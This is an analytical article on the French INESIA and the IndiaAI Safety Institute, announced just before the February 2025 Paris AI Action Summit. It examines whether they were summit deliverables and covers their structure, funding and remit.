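# The French and Indian AI safety institutes announced before the Paris AI Action Summit

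## Government AI safety institutes and the summits before Paris

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and develops the science of measuring their risks, usually without power to regulate. India's electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (2025). France launched its Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA, on 31 January. The two countries co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February.

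The dates raise two questions. The first is whether the co-chairs used their institutes as summit deliverables, meaning results that a government prepares or times to show at an international summit. The second is about clustering. In the early years governments tended to announce such institutes in the weeks around an AI summit, and the question is why they later mostly stopped.

### What an institute does

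*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces government AI safety institutes to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute soon after. The United States announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan followed within months. The paper calls these three institutes the first wave. All three are technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

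The institutes mainly evaluate models, giving them tasks to find out what they can do and how they behave. The British institute tested whether models could help someone carry out a cyber-attack or supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. It also tested whether they could carry out sequences of actions on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could bypass their safeguards through prompting. The institutes' other work builds on this testing. They do research, for example on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. They help to write standards, as the American institute did with its draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. They also cooperate with companies and other governments, and the summits made this cooperation visible.

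The institutes shared a name but differed widely in resources and role. Britain had put about £100 million into its institute and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development. Araujo and colleagues found that, as of autumn 2024, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

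First-wave institutes can't compel companies to act as a regulator can, so they depend on voluntary cooperation. By contrast, the European Union's AI Office does some of the same testing work but also regulates the EU market for AI. Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government still helps an institute get access to models, since a company that refuses may face stricter rules later. They also see advantages in the lack of regulatory power, because a small expert staff can move quickly and stay out of political fights. Critics have complained that the institutes are too close to the industry they test, duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and neglect matters such as bias or national competitiveness.

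A body with no authority over anyone seldom needs a new law, so a minister can announce the body at short notice, which makes it a convenient deliverable for a summit.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, says India was among the 29 jurisdictions present. In their joint declaration, the participants focused on "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and were particularly concerned about deliberate misuse, loss of control, and risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain launched its AI safety institute at the summit.

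South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The agenda had widened from safety to include innovation and inclusivity. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments. Governments also announced plans for a network of institutes, which the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) presented as the main result.

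The ministers in Seoul also hoped to have proposals ready for Paris on thresholds, meaning the point at which a frontier model's risks would count as severe unless reduced. They expected the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before the Paris meeting. France took over the series and replaced "safety" in the title with "action". The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the technology's opportunities in health, education and labour before its challenges.

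Araujo and colleagues remarked in passing that the first two summits were key events for news about institutes. This is the earliest form of the observation that announcements cluster around summits, though they gave no count. In October 2024 they also guessed that France might use its summit to start a second wave of institutes, concerned with innovation and the benefits of AI as well as safety. They thought this model could appeal to developing countries, such as India. Within four months, the French and Indian governments had each announced an institute. Araujo and colleagues could make their guess from the politics of the summit alone, since they said they had too little information to analyse a second wave.

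### What governments agreed in Seoul

France and India had not promised in Seoul to create institutes, so their announcements of January 2025 cannot be explained as meeting an obligation before the next summit.

On the first day of the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the short *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. Its wording is soft throughout. The signatories "commend" work to create or expand government-backed institutions, including AI safety institutes. They express an intent to take steps toward a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, exchanging or jointly building evaluations, and setting up shared technical resources. The signatories also express a "shared ambition"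 to develop an international network. The statement does not commit any of them to founding an institute, and it includes no deadline or funding. The British press release of the same day used much firmer language and described nations as having committed to launch the network.

France signed. India did not. The other signatories were Australia, Canada, the EU, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

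India joined a broader agreement a day later. "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ministers from 27 countries, including France and India, and a representative of the EU as parties to the text. The ministers affirm the "unique role" of AI safety institutes and plan to share best practices and test data through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". The phrase "or other relevant institutions" meant that a government could sign without having to create a safety institute, because a university laboratory or a standards office would be enough.

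The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' general text to which the Statement of Intent is an annex, has the same loophole. In the version published by the UK government, leaders support efforts to create or expand institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". The French government later invoked the Declaration. *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025), from Campus France, the public agency that promotes French higher education abroad, describes INESIA as in line with the Declaration's priorities. That is accurate, but the Declaration doesn't explain why France acted in January 2025 or why it needed a new institute.

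### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its members later renamed, launched six months after the Seoul summit. The US Departments of Commerce and State opened its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, according to the launch fact sheet from NIST (2024), the standards agency that housed the American institute. The United States was the first chair, and the other founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and Britain.

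That list differs from the list of Seoul signatories. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not join separately, though the EU was a member. Kenya joined without signing the Statement of Intent, so signing cannot have been a condition of entry. Having an institute doesn't seem to have been a condition either. A month earlier, Araujo and colleagues had listed seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like it, and Australia, Kenya and South Korea were not among them.

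France had a seat in the Network more than two months before it had an institute of its own, thanks to a smaller arrangement. On 23 May 2024, the day after the Seoul summit closed, LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, announced in *AI* (2024) an agreement with Inria, the national research institute for computer science, to set up an AI evaluation centre. Araujo and colleagues counted this centre as France's equivalent of an institute but could not establish its funding. The government, quoted by Campus France, later said that INESIA, the new institute, would let France "play a full role" in the Network. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, called INESIA France's contribution to the Network.

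India was not a member of the Network, though it had attended both earlier summits. On 20 December 2024, its government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the scope and operating model of an institute. India's lack of an institute probably doesn't explain its absence from the Network, since Kenya was a member without having one.

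The members agreed to work together on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including countries at different stages of development. American, British and Singaporean experts had already led a first joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when it should be working from a given source. Small differences in method affected the results, which is a problem for institutes that hope to rely on one another's findings.

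Membership did not guarantee access to the most sensitive material. Thurnherr (2025) notes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that members promised to share research, domestic test results and tools only "as appropriate". She argues that Britain and the United States, where frontier companies are based, should share evaluation standards and testing software freely but withhold results obtained before a model's release, because leaks could damage the companies' trust and help competitors. If they followed that advice, a new member would gain methods and a place in the discussion, but not pre-release test results.

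The Network also planned its work around the summits, as officials in this field commonly did by then. NIST described the San Francisco meeting as a step toward the Paris summit. Members treated the Llama exercise as a pilot for broader joint tests before February, and they hoped to present shared principles on AI-generated content in Paris.

### How to recognise a summit deliverable

The French hosts themselves used the word "deliverables". Le Voyer spoke of scientists contributing to "initiatives and deliverables for the Summit", and the French government listed among the summit's results a tool that compares the energy performance of more than 200 AI models. That tool is easy to classify as a deliverable because it was new and the hosts launched it at the event. An institute is harder to classify, because a government may want one for its own reasons and still choose the date with a summit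 in mind. Five tests help decide whether an institute counts as a summit deliverable.

1. Timing. How close to the summit did the announcement fall, and how surprising is that? Between the end of Bletchley and the opening of Paris, the two weeks before a summit made up about 6 per cent of all days. Widen the window to four weeks on either side and it takes in about a quarter of them, so a loose definition of "around a summit" will find clusters that mean nothing.
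2. A stated link. Did ministers or officials connect the institute with the summit when they announced it? This is the most direct evidence of intent. Silence is weaker evidence, because a minister speaking to a domestic audience may have no reason to mention a meeting abroad.
3. Display by the hosts. Did they present the institute at the summit, in speeches or in the list of results? A government that prepares something to show will normally show it.
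4. Readiness on the day. Did the institute have a legal form, money and staff? If it had none of these, the calendar probably set the date.
5. Follow-through. Did it go on to hire people, run tests and publish them once the summit was over?

Hosting a summit keeps ministers' attention on AI for months, and they may make pending decisions during that time without planning a showpiece. Even very close dates therefore don't prove that a government timed an announcement for the summit.

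An institute can score well on the first three tests and still have substance. Britain launched its institute at the Bletchley summit, which it hosted, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was still citing the launch with pride in Seoul, so the institute can reasonably be called a summit deliverable. It also had an existing taskforce behind it and £100 million in initial funding, and it published results from its tests of advanced models on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened.

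## France announces its institute on 31 January 2025

Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit opened. InDiplomacy (2025), citing the French foreign ministry, quoted her as saying that the institute would help France "understand intelligence models to build trust", so that everyone could use AI with confidence. INESIA's full name translates as National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence. *Sécurité* can also mean safety, and English-language accounts of the launch use both words.

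The economy ministry made a similar argument in its press release, which Campus France quotes. The ministry wanted tools to guarantee AI's security, so that France could support the technology's development and set a framework for its use in medicine, education, industry and information. It held that supporting innovation had to go together with anticipating risks. It also mentioned national security, but the quoted passages do not mention loss of control or biotechnology, which had worried the governments at Bletchley. On this account, France needed a safety institute mostly so that people would trust AI enough to adopt it.

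Officials connected the institute with Seoul more clearly than with Paris. Campus France ties INESIA to the Seoul Declaration and the International Network, but none of the words it attributes to the ministry mention the Paris summit. InDiplomacy's version goes back to Bletchley and doesn't mention Paris. Campus France made the connection itself, writing on the summit's opening day that the government had announced INESIA just as the summit week opened. That is not quite right, since the announcement came on 31 January and the week of events began on 6 February. The ministry's apparent silence about the summit is weak evidence either way, because a French press officer could assume ten days beforehand that every journalist had it in mind.

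InDiplomacy, Campus France, Inria and LNE described the launch, but none gave a budget, a headcount or a date for the first results.

### Four existing bodies under two supervisors

INESIA is an arrangement under which four public bodies follow a common strategy. It has no legal personality, and the government created no new entity, as Fabien Le Voyer of Inria explained. Two parts of central government steer these bodies: the general secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the directorate general for enterprise (DGE), the economy ministry's department for business and industry. A minister told the defence committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the SGDSN and the DGE were also taking part in work on cyber threats and AI for an update of France's strategic review.

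The four members have different roles. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, draws up schemes for evaluating the security of AI systems and advises the people who build them, according to the government press kit *Faire de la France une puissance de l’IA* (Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle, 2025). LNE, the national testing laboratory, brings experience in measurement. It reports more than 15 years of work on AI and over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems (LNE, 2025). Much of that experience must predate today's large language models.

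Inria, the computer science institute, supplies research. Le Voyer expected it to lead a national programme on AI evaluation and to draw in universities and other laboratories. The fourth member, PEReN, is the economy ministry's centre of expertise on digital regulation. It already worked with Inria's RegalIA project, which since 2020 has built software to examine how platforms such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. Regulators examining a company's AI system often have to infer its behaviour from the outside in a similar way.

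The interministerial committee gave INESIA three fields of work:

- analysing systemic risks that bear on national security
- supporting the people who put AI regulation into practice
- evaluating how well AI models perform and how dependable they are

LNE's list is nearly the same, but has "securing advanced models" instead of systemic risks. The most capable models therefore seem to fall mainly under security. Given who supervises the security work, its results are also the least likely to be made public.

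The advantage of this arrangement is that the experts and laboratories were already in place. But a body without legal personality can't hire anyone, sign a contract or hold money in its own name, so one of its members or another agency has to do these things for it. The members also keep their own managers and priorities. Le Voyer presented the lack of legal personality as no obstacle to working together, and for research that may well be true. But legal personality matters more when the state wants to pay for something, as auditors found later in the year.

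### How the remit differs from the British one

The British institute is a dedicated team that focuses on the most advanced models. Le Voyer said that INESIA would join the other safety institutes "with a major difference". INESIA works within the EU's AI Act, and it covers more than security and more than generative or advanced systems.

He said INESIA would provide metrics, methods and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These articles set requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, on matters including robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the British institute mostly tests and the EU's AI Office supervises. The regulatory part of INESIA's remit therefore largely concerns systems that the British institute was not meant to examine.

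Like the British institute, INESIA doesn't regulate anybody, but it is closer to the regulators. A British evaluation can inform a company or a minister, and the company can then choose whether to change its model. If INESIA develops a sound way to measure the robustness of a high-risk system, a regulator could use the method to decide whether the system meets its legal obligations, a use that such technical work wouldn't have in Britain.

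There is a good case for the wider remit, because most of the AI that French hospitals, banks and employers will have to defend before a regulator is far less advanced than frontier models, and somebody has to establish how to test it. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, said in the same interview that research teams around the world were studying evaluation without any organised movement, while new models came out every month. A public programme could help organise this research.

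The drawback is that a small institute can take on more kinds of work than it can do well. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a cyber-attack needs different people and equipment from testing a medical device or comparing chatbots on questions in French. INESIA has promised to do work of all these kinds. It would only partly meet the expectations of a foreign government looking for a French counterpart to the British AI safety institute.

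### More than a year of preparation

In January 2024, a year before INESIA's launch, the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne proposed a similar body in *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA*. This French AI authority would rigorously evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced technology and help AI companies manage those risks. The think tank had made similar recommendations in April 2023, months before the Bletchley summit. It noted that Britain, the United States and Singapore had since announced safety institutes, and that France was now late.

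The think tank wanted France to begin in 2024 with an evaluation centre that would bring existing bodies together. According to the summary of the Institut Montaigne note, such a centre could be a precursor to the authority. INESIA looks much like this centre, since it pools existing bodies and evaluates models, though it was announced a month after the target year ended. France did not announce an authority, and nothing in the launch material suggests that INESIA was meant to become one.

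The resemblance doesn't prove that officials took the idea from the note. Le Voyer said around the time of the Paris summit that Inria had been working on these questions with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for over a year, so the joint work must have begun by early 2024. Inria's bilateral agreements with the three went back several years. The think tank and the officials were also both looking at the UK's institute as an example. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said in *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* that it and Inria were becoming partners in safety research.

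The May 2024 agreement between LNE and Inria on a joint evaluation centre is the clearest evidence of preparation. They planned to use the centre to run an "AI Evaluation" programme, whose methods were meant to help carry out the obligations in the European AI regulation and serve France's international initiatives. Eight months before Chappaz's announcement, half of INESIA's members had agreed on much of its technical work and on the link to EU law that Le Voyer later called its distinguishing feature.

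The launch in January 2025 gave this cooperation a common strategy, supervision by the SGDSN and the DGE, and a name that foreign counterparts would recognise. These additions were modest but useful, because two laboratories with a contract can't easily speak for France in a network of government institutes and have no particular claim on the security services' attention. The long preparation suggests that officials did not invent INESIA for the summit in a few weeks. It explains why France had something to announce, but not why the government chose 31 January.

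### "Une première en Europe"

Within a week of the announcement, the government was using INESIA in its publicity around the summit. The interministerial committee on AI met on 6 February 2025, the first day of the week of events and four days before the summit itself. The prime minister, François Bayrou, wrote the opening editorial of the committee's press kit. He began with the sudden arrival of DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had alarmed Western governments and investors in late January, and called for a European awakening. After discussing research centres, sites for data centres and public purchasing, he wrote that France was creating trust through INESIA, which he called "une première en Europe", a first in Europe.

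Further on, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle repeated the claim in slightly different words, calling INESIA the first European institute for the evaluation and security of AI. If Europe means the continent, this is wrong. Britain had launched its institute in November 2023, and the British government described it as the world's first in a press release that UKTIN reposted. The committee must have known this, since it named the United Kingdom among the members of the institutes' network on the same page.

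If Europe means the European Union, the claim is much better supported. In *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, described France as the only EU country that belonged to the International Network and was setting up a safety institute. The EU's AI Office is not a national body, so INESIA was the first national institute of its kind in an EU member state. Bayrou could have made that narrower claim without misleading anyone.

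The committee described France's position as "singular" because France would analyse systemic risks, support regulators and help to build evaluation tools. It may also have meant that this combination of roles was new. That fairly describes how INESIA differs from the British institute, but it doesn't make INESIA the first European institute.

France had been a founding member of the network of safety institutes since November 2024, so the committee was also wrong to say that INESIA allowed France to join it. LNE made much the same claim to its readers on 10 February. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had described its members as safety institutes and "government mandated offices", so countries without an institute could belong. INESIA gave France a better-defined body to represent it at the meetings.

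The government gave the institute little space in its press kit. The committee listed four priorities for the next stage of the national AI strategy: computing infrastructure, talent, wider use of AI and trustworthy AI. INESIA came under trustworthy AI, with a few lines of text and a box near the end of the part on national strategy. The 35 sites that France was offering for data centres got far more attention. The box lists the network's members twice in a row, once with the United States and once without, probably because it was edited in a hurry.

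INESIA's four members all signed a paper on the cyber risks of AI that ANSSI presented on 7 February. A new Franco-Chilean AI centre, launched at the summit, planned a joint project with INESIA as one of its five priorities for 2025. Inria reported that the partners wanted to develop methods, benchmarks and tools for making AI systems reliable, robust, secure and transparent. The prime minister's editorial also mentioned INESIA. Less than two weeks after its announcement, the institute still had no legal existence and its budget was not public.

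### Money without an operator

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, reported that the state had earmarked €36 million for INESIA from France 2030, the national investment plan. By 30 June 2025, five months after the launch, the state had neither committed nor paid any of this, and had not yet named an operator, the agency that would handle the money.

INESIA was one of seven items, totalling €221 million, in the auditors' table on embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI. The state had committed all the money it had programmed for the other six, but those programmes were all much older. They had taken between one and twenty months to get from a first announcement to a first commitment of funds, so it was fairly ordinary for France 2030 that INESIA had no funds committed after five months. The Cour complained of slow starts across the strategy's whole second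 phase, in which the government had used only 35 per cent of the money by the same date.

The lack of an operator is more significant, since five of the other six programmes had one, usually the public investment bank Bpifrance. INESIA had no legal personality, so it could not receive the money itself, and none of its four members had been named operator. The government had prepared the institute for over a year and announced it with some ceremony, but it still lacked the administrative means to spend its budget.

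€36 million is also not a large sum to cover national security risks, support for regulation and performance testing. It is about a third of the £100 million that Britain first put into an institute with a narrower remit. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because INESIA's members already had staff and laboratories, while Britain had to build these up from a small taskforce.

The Cour asked the government to give INESIA concrete form, in the same sentence as a request about the pledges of the Paris summit. Later in the chapter, in a section on getting companies to adopt AI, it called on the state to speed up the institute to give businesses more confidence. The auditors investigated mostly between March and May 2025, held hearings in September and approved the text in early October. Before publishing it, they sent a draft to the administrations concerned for a response, so the ministries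 could have told them if INESIA was running by the autumn.

### Tests and research in 2025 and 2026

The French bodies produced work in this period, but it is hard to tell how much of it to attribute to INESIA. InDiplomacy reported that France had supplied cybersecurity testing datasets for a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, which also tested how models performed in several languages. It reported this together with the launch, so the French probably prepared the data before INESIA existed. The datasets show that France had something useful to offer other institutes, but they are little evidence of what INESIA added.

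A ranking of language models for French raises the same difficulty. Le Voyer presented it as part of Inria's work through INESIA and said that the national AI coordination office, LNE, the computing agency GENCI and the company Hugging Face would take part. One of the tests would use questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam. The ranking was online by November 2025. The Cour credited Inria with leading the work and didn't mention INESIA in that connection. The ranking measures how well models handle the French language and culture, which is useful to a French company choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether a model could help with an attack or escape control.

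Other testing work did not depend on the institute. The Cour noted that France had won a part in all five of the EU's co-financed schemes for AI testing facilities, where developers can try out systems in fields such as health and farming. France was also coordinating TestAI, a project preparing for EU facilities that will check whether AI systems comply with the AI Act. In March 2025 Inria signed a partnership with Viginum, the SGDSN service that watches for foreign interference online. INESIA was meant to give France's evaluation projects a common direction, but the Cour's passages on the institute do not mention a completed evaluation or a joint work programme.

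The largest later development came in September 2026, when Inria launched a research programme on AI evaluation with €13.5 million from France 2030. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, describes its aim as evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The programme appears to fulfil one of the missions Le Voyer had listed for INESIA, a research programme led by Inria. In a May 2024 agreement, Inria and LNE had already planned a programme with the same name, "AI Evaluation". The launch came more than two years after that agreement and almost twenty months after Chappaz's announcement.

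LaLIST doesn't mention INESIA, and it is unclear whether the €13.5 million comes out of the €36 million that the Cour found unused. If it does, a little over a third of INESIA's money now has a use, and Inria is in effect the operator for that part. It is also unclear how many people work for INESIA, or whether it has tested any company's model before release, as the British institute has.

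## India announces its institute on 30 January 2025

India announced its institute a day before France did, at a press event that was mostly about computer chips and a future Indian AI model. Ashwini Vaishnaw spoke to journalists at Electronics Niketan in New Delhi, the headquarters of the electronics and IT ministry, MeitY. The official event page, NeGD's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), names the model in its title but mentions the institute only in the description.

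The event belonged to the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the cabinet had approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) lists four announcements in this order:

- access to more than 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models
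- a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other applications rest
- the IndiaAI Safety Institute
- funding for 18 applications in farming, learning disabilities, and climate and disaster management

The chip tender probably determined the date of the event. MeitY had asked cloud companies for offers in August 2024, and it opened the financial bids on 22 January 2025, eight days before the event. It attached several pages of hourly chip prices to the press release. But the institute didn't depend on this tender, so the tender doesn't explain why Vaishnaw announced the institute on the same day.

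The other big subject was DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn the world's attention in the preceding days because it seemed to rival American models at a much lower cost. According to NDTV's *Union Minister Praises China's DeepSeek AI, Makes An India Comparison*, Vaishnaw praised the company and likened its frugality to his own government's efforts to build an Indian model. He said at the event that India would host DeepSeek on its own servers to address privacy concerns (Singh, 2025, *India to host DeepSeek on its servers to address privacy concerns*). In Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), the government claimed about nine times as many GPUs as DeepSeek and two thirds as many as ChatGPT. Vaishnaw hoped for an Indian model within six months, though the same release gives eight to ten months further down.

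The bureau wrote that safety "remains top priority for the government", but it used one of its four subheadings for DeepSeek and none for the institute. News reports also said little about the institute. IANS's *India likely to launch its own safe, affordable AI model* covered it in one of twelve paragraphs. ThePrint's *Global AI race*, a short agency report, mentioned it in half a sentence, among a "slew of announcements".

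Neither MeitY nor the bureau mentioned the Paris summit, then eleven days away. Such silence is usually weak evidence, but these officials did cite favourable foreign opinion, namely praise at Davos for the computing facility and a Stanford ranking of AI education. Their silence about Paris is therefore somewhat stronger evidence than the French economy ministry's. *Neural Network*, the AI Knowledge Consortium's policy newsletter, covered both the institute and the summit in February, but as separate items.

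### A hub, its partners and eight existing projects

India chose a hub-and-spoke model for the institute, in which a small central office coordinates projects that universities, companies and other partners carry out. The IndiaAI Mission would incubate the hub. Partners would join by taking up projects under Safe and Trusted, one of the Mission's seven pillars. MeitY wanted the research to use Indian datasets and suit the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity.

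India's institute would mostly get others to build tools, unlike the British institute, which had its own team of testers. The emphasis on Indian data makes sense because a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Tamil, and foreign institutes have little reason to check. The ministry had already selected eight projects.

| Subject | Who does the work | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Machine unlearning | IIT Jodhpur | Make open-source generative models forget chosen material without spoiling their general performance |
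| Synthetic data | IIT Roorkee | Generate data and methods that reduce bias during training |
| Bias mitigation | NIT Raipur | Reduce bias in medical image analysis and diagnosis |
| Explainable AI | DIAT Pune and Mindgraph Technology | Analyse human activity in crowded places with results that people can interpret |
| Privacy | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Center | Train models across separate sites in a way that withstands attacks |
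| Ethical certification | IIIT Delhi and the Telecommunication Engineering Center | Certify the fairness of AI systems in three steps |
| Algorithm auditing | Civic Data Labs | Let citizens take part in auditing automated decisions |
| Governance testing | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Center | Fill gaps in existing tests for uses of large language models |

Three of the eight projects concern bias or fairness. None is meant to test whether a model could help with a cyber-attack or escape human control, which were among the main worries at the Bletchley summit. The governance-testing project is closest to the usual work of an AI safety institute, and the unlearning project could in principle lead to ways of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The ministry did not describe either as a test of frontier models.

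MeitY also advertised a second call for projects, with five themes:

- watermarking and labelling
- ethical AI frameworks
- risk assessment and management
- tools for stress-testing AI systems
- tools for detecting deepfakes

All this work predated the institute, and Vaishnaw's addition was to put the existing grants under a named body. The government had given parliament the same list of eight projects on 20 December 2024 and had opened the second call on 10 December. *Government launches second round of EoI for Indian organisations* gives the deadline for applications as 9 January 2025, three weeks before the event, although MeitY still described the call as open on 30 January. The longer agency report in Daily Excelsior's *Global AI race* wrongly describes the eight projects as approved under the new institute, although their approval came first.

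### No director, statute or budget of its own

Vaishnaw did not name a director. MeitY listed the senior officials at the event but did not give any of them a post at the institute. They included Abhishek Singh, the chief executive of IndiaAI, the ministry division that runs the Mission.

The ministry cited no statute or other legal act creating the institute, but the British, American and French institutes were also created administratively. France had, however, named the members and supervisors of its institute, INESIA, while India had only a list of grant-holders and an intention to find partners.

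The ministry also did not give the institute a budget, stating only the total for the whole Mission, which also had to pay for chips, training, start-ups and applications. The government was releasing that money slowly. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute’s Stakeholder Consultation* (2024) puts the Mission's allocation for the 2024–25 financial year at ₹551.75 crore, about 5 per cent of the total. The Mission also has a four-year sunset clause, according to the Press Information Bureau. If the four years run from the cabinet's approval, the institute will need an extension or a new parent programme in 2028.

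The next day IndiaAI published *India Takes the Lead* (2025), an article solely about the institute. It repeats the ministry's text almost word for word and doesn't fill these gaps.

The bureau's release also appears rushed. Its counts for each type of GPU add up to 21,576, not the announced 18,693, and it misnames Mindgraph Technology, a partner in one of the safety projects, as "Minecraft Technologies".

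### The consultation of 2024 and Derek O'Brien's question

Indian officials had been considering an institute for several months. In September 2024 a commentator for the Carnegie Endowment found little clarity and a good deal of scepticism about the idea in Delhi. Many people believed, mostly wrongly, that the foreign institutes made rules, and so saw an Indian one as an extension of the regulatory state. This suspicion made an institute harder to promote.

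The commentator asked why India needed to copy anyone. The country had already built rules into its digital public infrastructure, such as shared systems for identity and payments, instead of relying on law alone. Indian officials call this a techno-legal approach, and Vaishnaw used the same term for the institute in January.

MeitY held a consultation in October. Later that month Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a technology policy think tank in New Delhi, already expected the institute to fall under the Safe and Trusted pillar. In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Sahiba (2024) recommended a hub-and-spoke model with start-ups, civil society and government bodies among the spokes. The institute would test systems, help set standards, and advise policymakers and companies. Sahiba wanted it to have good funding and leading researchers and to focus on AI as people use it in sectors such as health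 care, finance and logistics, and thought it could become the first such institute in the Global South. The ministry's announcement matched the advice on structure but did not mention money or staff.

The law firm Ikigai Law held a roundtable on the same subject. According to Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute*, the participants agreed that the institute should not be a regulator like the EU's AI Office. Some thought companies would talk more freely to a trusted adviser. They disagreed more about structure. Several wanted a central coordinating hub with spokes, so that experts in fields such as farming and health could contribute, while others preferred a consortium of universities, companies and government bodies.

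By the end of the year, people outside government largely agreed that the institute should be advisory. Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house of parliament, asked the ministry whether the government saw the institute as an adviser and not a regulator, and whether it had settled how to choose the members. MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) contains the written reply that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, gave on 20 December.

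Prasada gave a single answer to all four parts of the question. He began with India's place in international rankings and then went through the Mission pillar by pillar, including a list of 27 planned data laboratories. He discussed the institute only in the last paragraph of the main text, where he described the consultation but did not say whether the institute would advise or regulate, or how anyone would become a member.

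"Adviser" would have been an easy answer, and most of the people consulted seem to have wanted it. Either the ministry hadn't decided or it preferred to keep its options open. Vaishnaw announced the institute six weeks later, and the ministry's text still did not directly address either of O'Brien's points. The consultation shows that the idea was not improvised for Paris, but the reply suggests that much of the design was still unsettled shortly before the announcement.

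### Looking for partners in 2025

The first commentary after the announcement accepted the model and focused on how to use it. Vision IAS's *Designing India's AI Safety Institute* (2025), a digest for civil service candidates, summarises a March 2025 article in *The Hindu* on the institute's design. The article pointed to start-ups building datasets in Indian languages and recommended that the institute work with its counterparts abroad.

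IndiaAI then invited institutions to become partners. Each successful applicant would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell", and the institute would divide the work among the cells according to their expertise. Universities, autonomous bodies and research organisations were among those eligible. TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem* gives the terms:

- an expert with more than ten years' experience in AI had to lead the cell
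- the cell needed at least three technical staff, one of them stationed at MeitY in New Delhi
- the partner had to meet at least half of the project's cost from its own resources
- partners could not spend IndiaAI's money on hardware

Applications closed on 9 June 2025, more than four months after the announcement. Under these terms, the ministry would get a small team in Delhi by borrowing one person from each partner, and it would pay for at most half the research. This is cheap and quick if enough universities agree. But a university that pays half the cost has good reason to propose work it already wanted to do, and a ban on buying hardware makes it harder to test large models.

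The minister, Vaishnaw, regarded the institute's loose structure as an advantage. On 15 September 2025 he called it "a virtual institute", a network in which each node had taken one problem to solve. Daily Excelsior's *India adopts techno legal approach for AI safety* reports that he contrasted this with countries that pass a law and then believe safety will follow. He said that where regulation and innovation conflicted, his government leaned towards innovation.

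Giving each problem to one node suits long research projects on subjects such as unlearning or deepfakes. It is less suited to testing a new model within a few weeks of its release, because that takes a team with several kinds of expertise, secure access to the model and someone in charge. France's institute is also a network, but its members are public bodies with permanent staff, whereas India's relied much more on project grants.

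Vaishnaw also said in September that India had 38,000 GPUs available for common use, against an original target of 10,000. The figure had roughly doubled since January. The ministry could evidently move fast on the parts of the Mission it cared about most.

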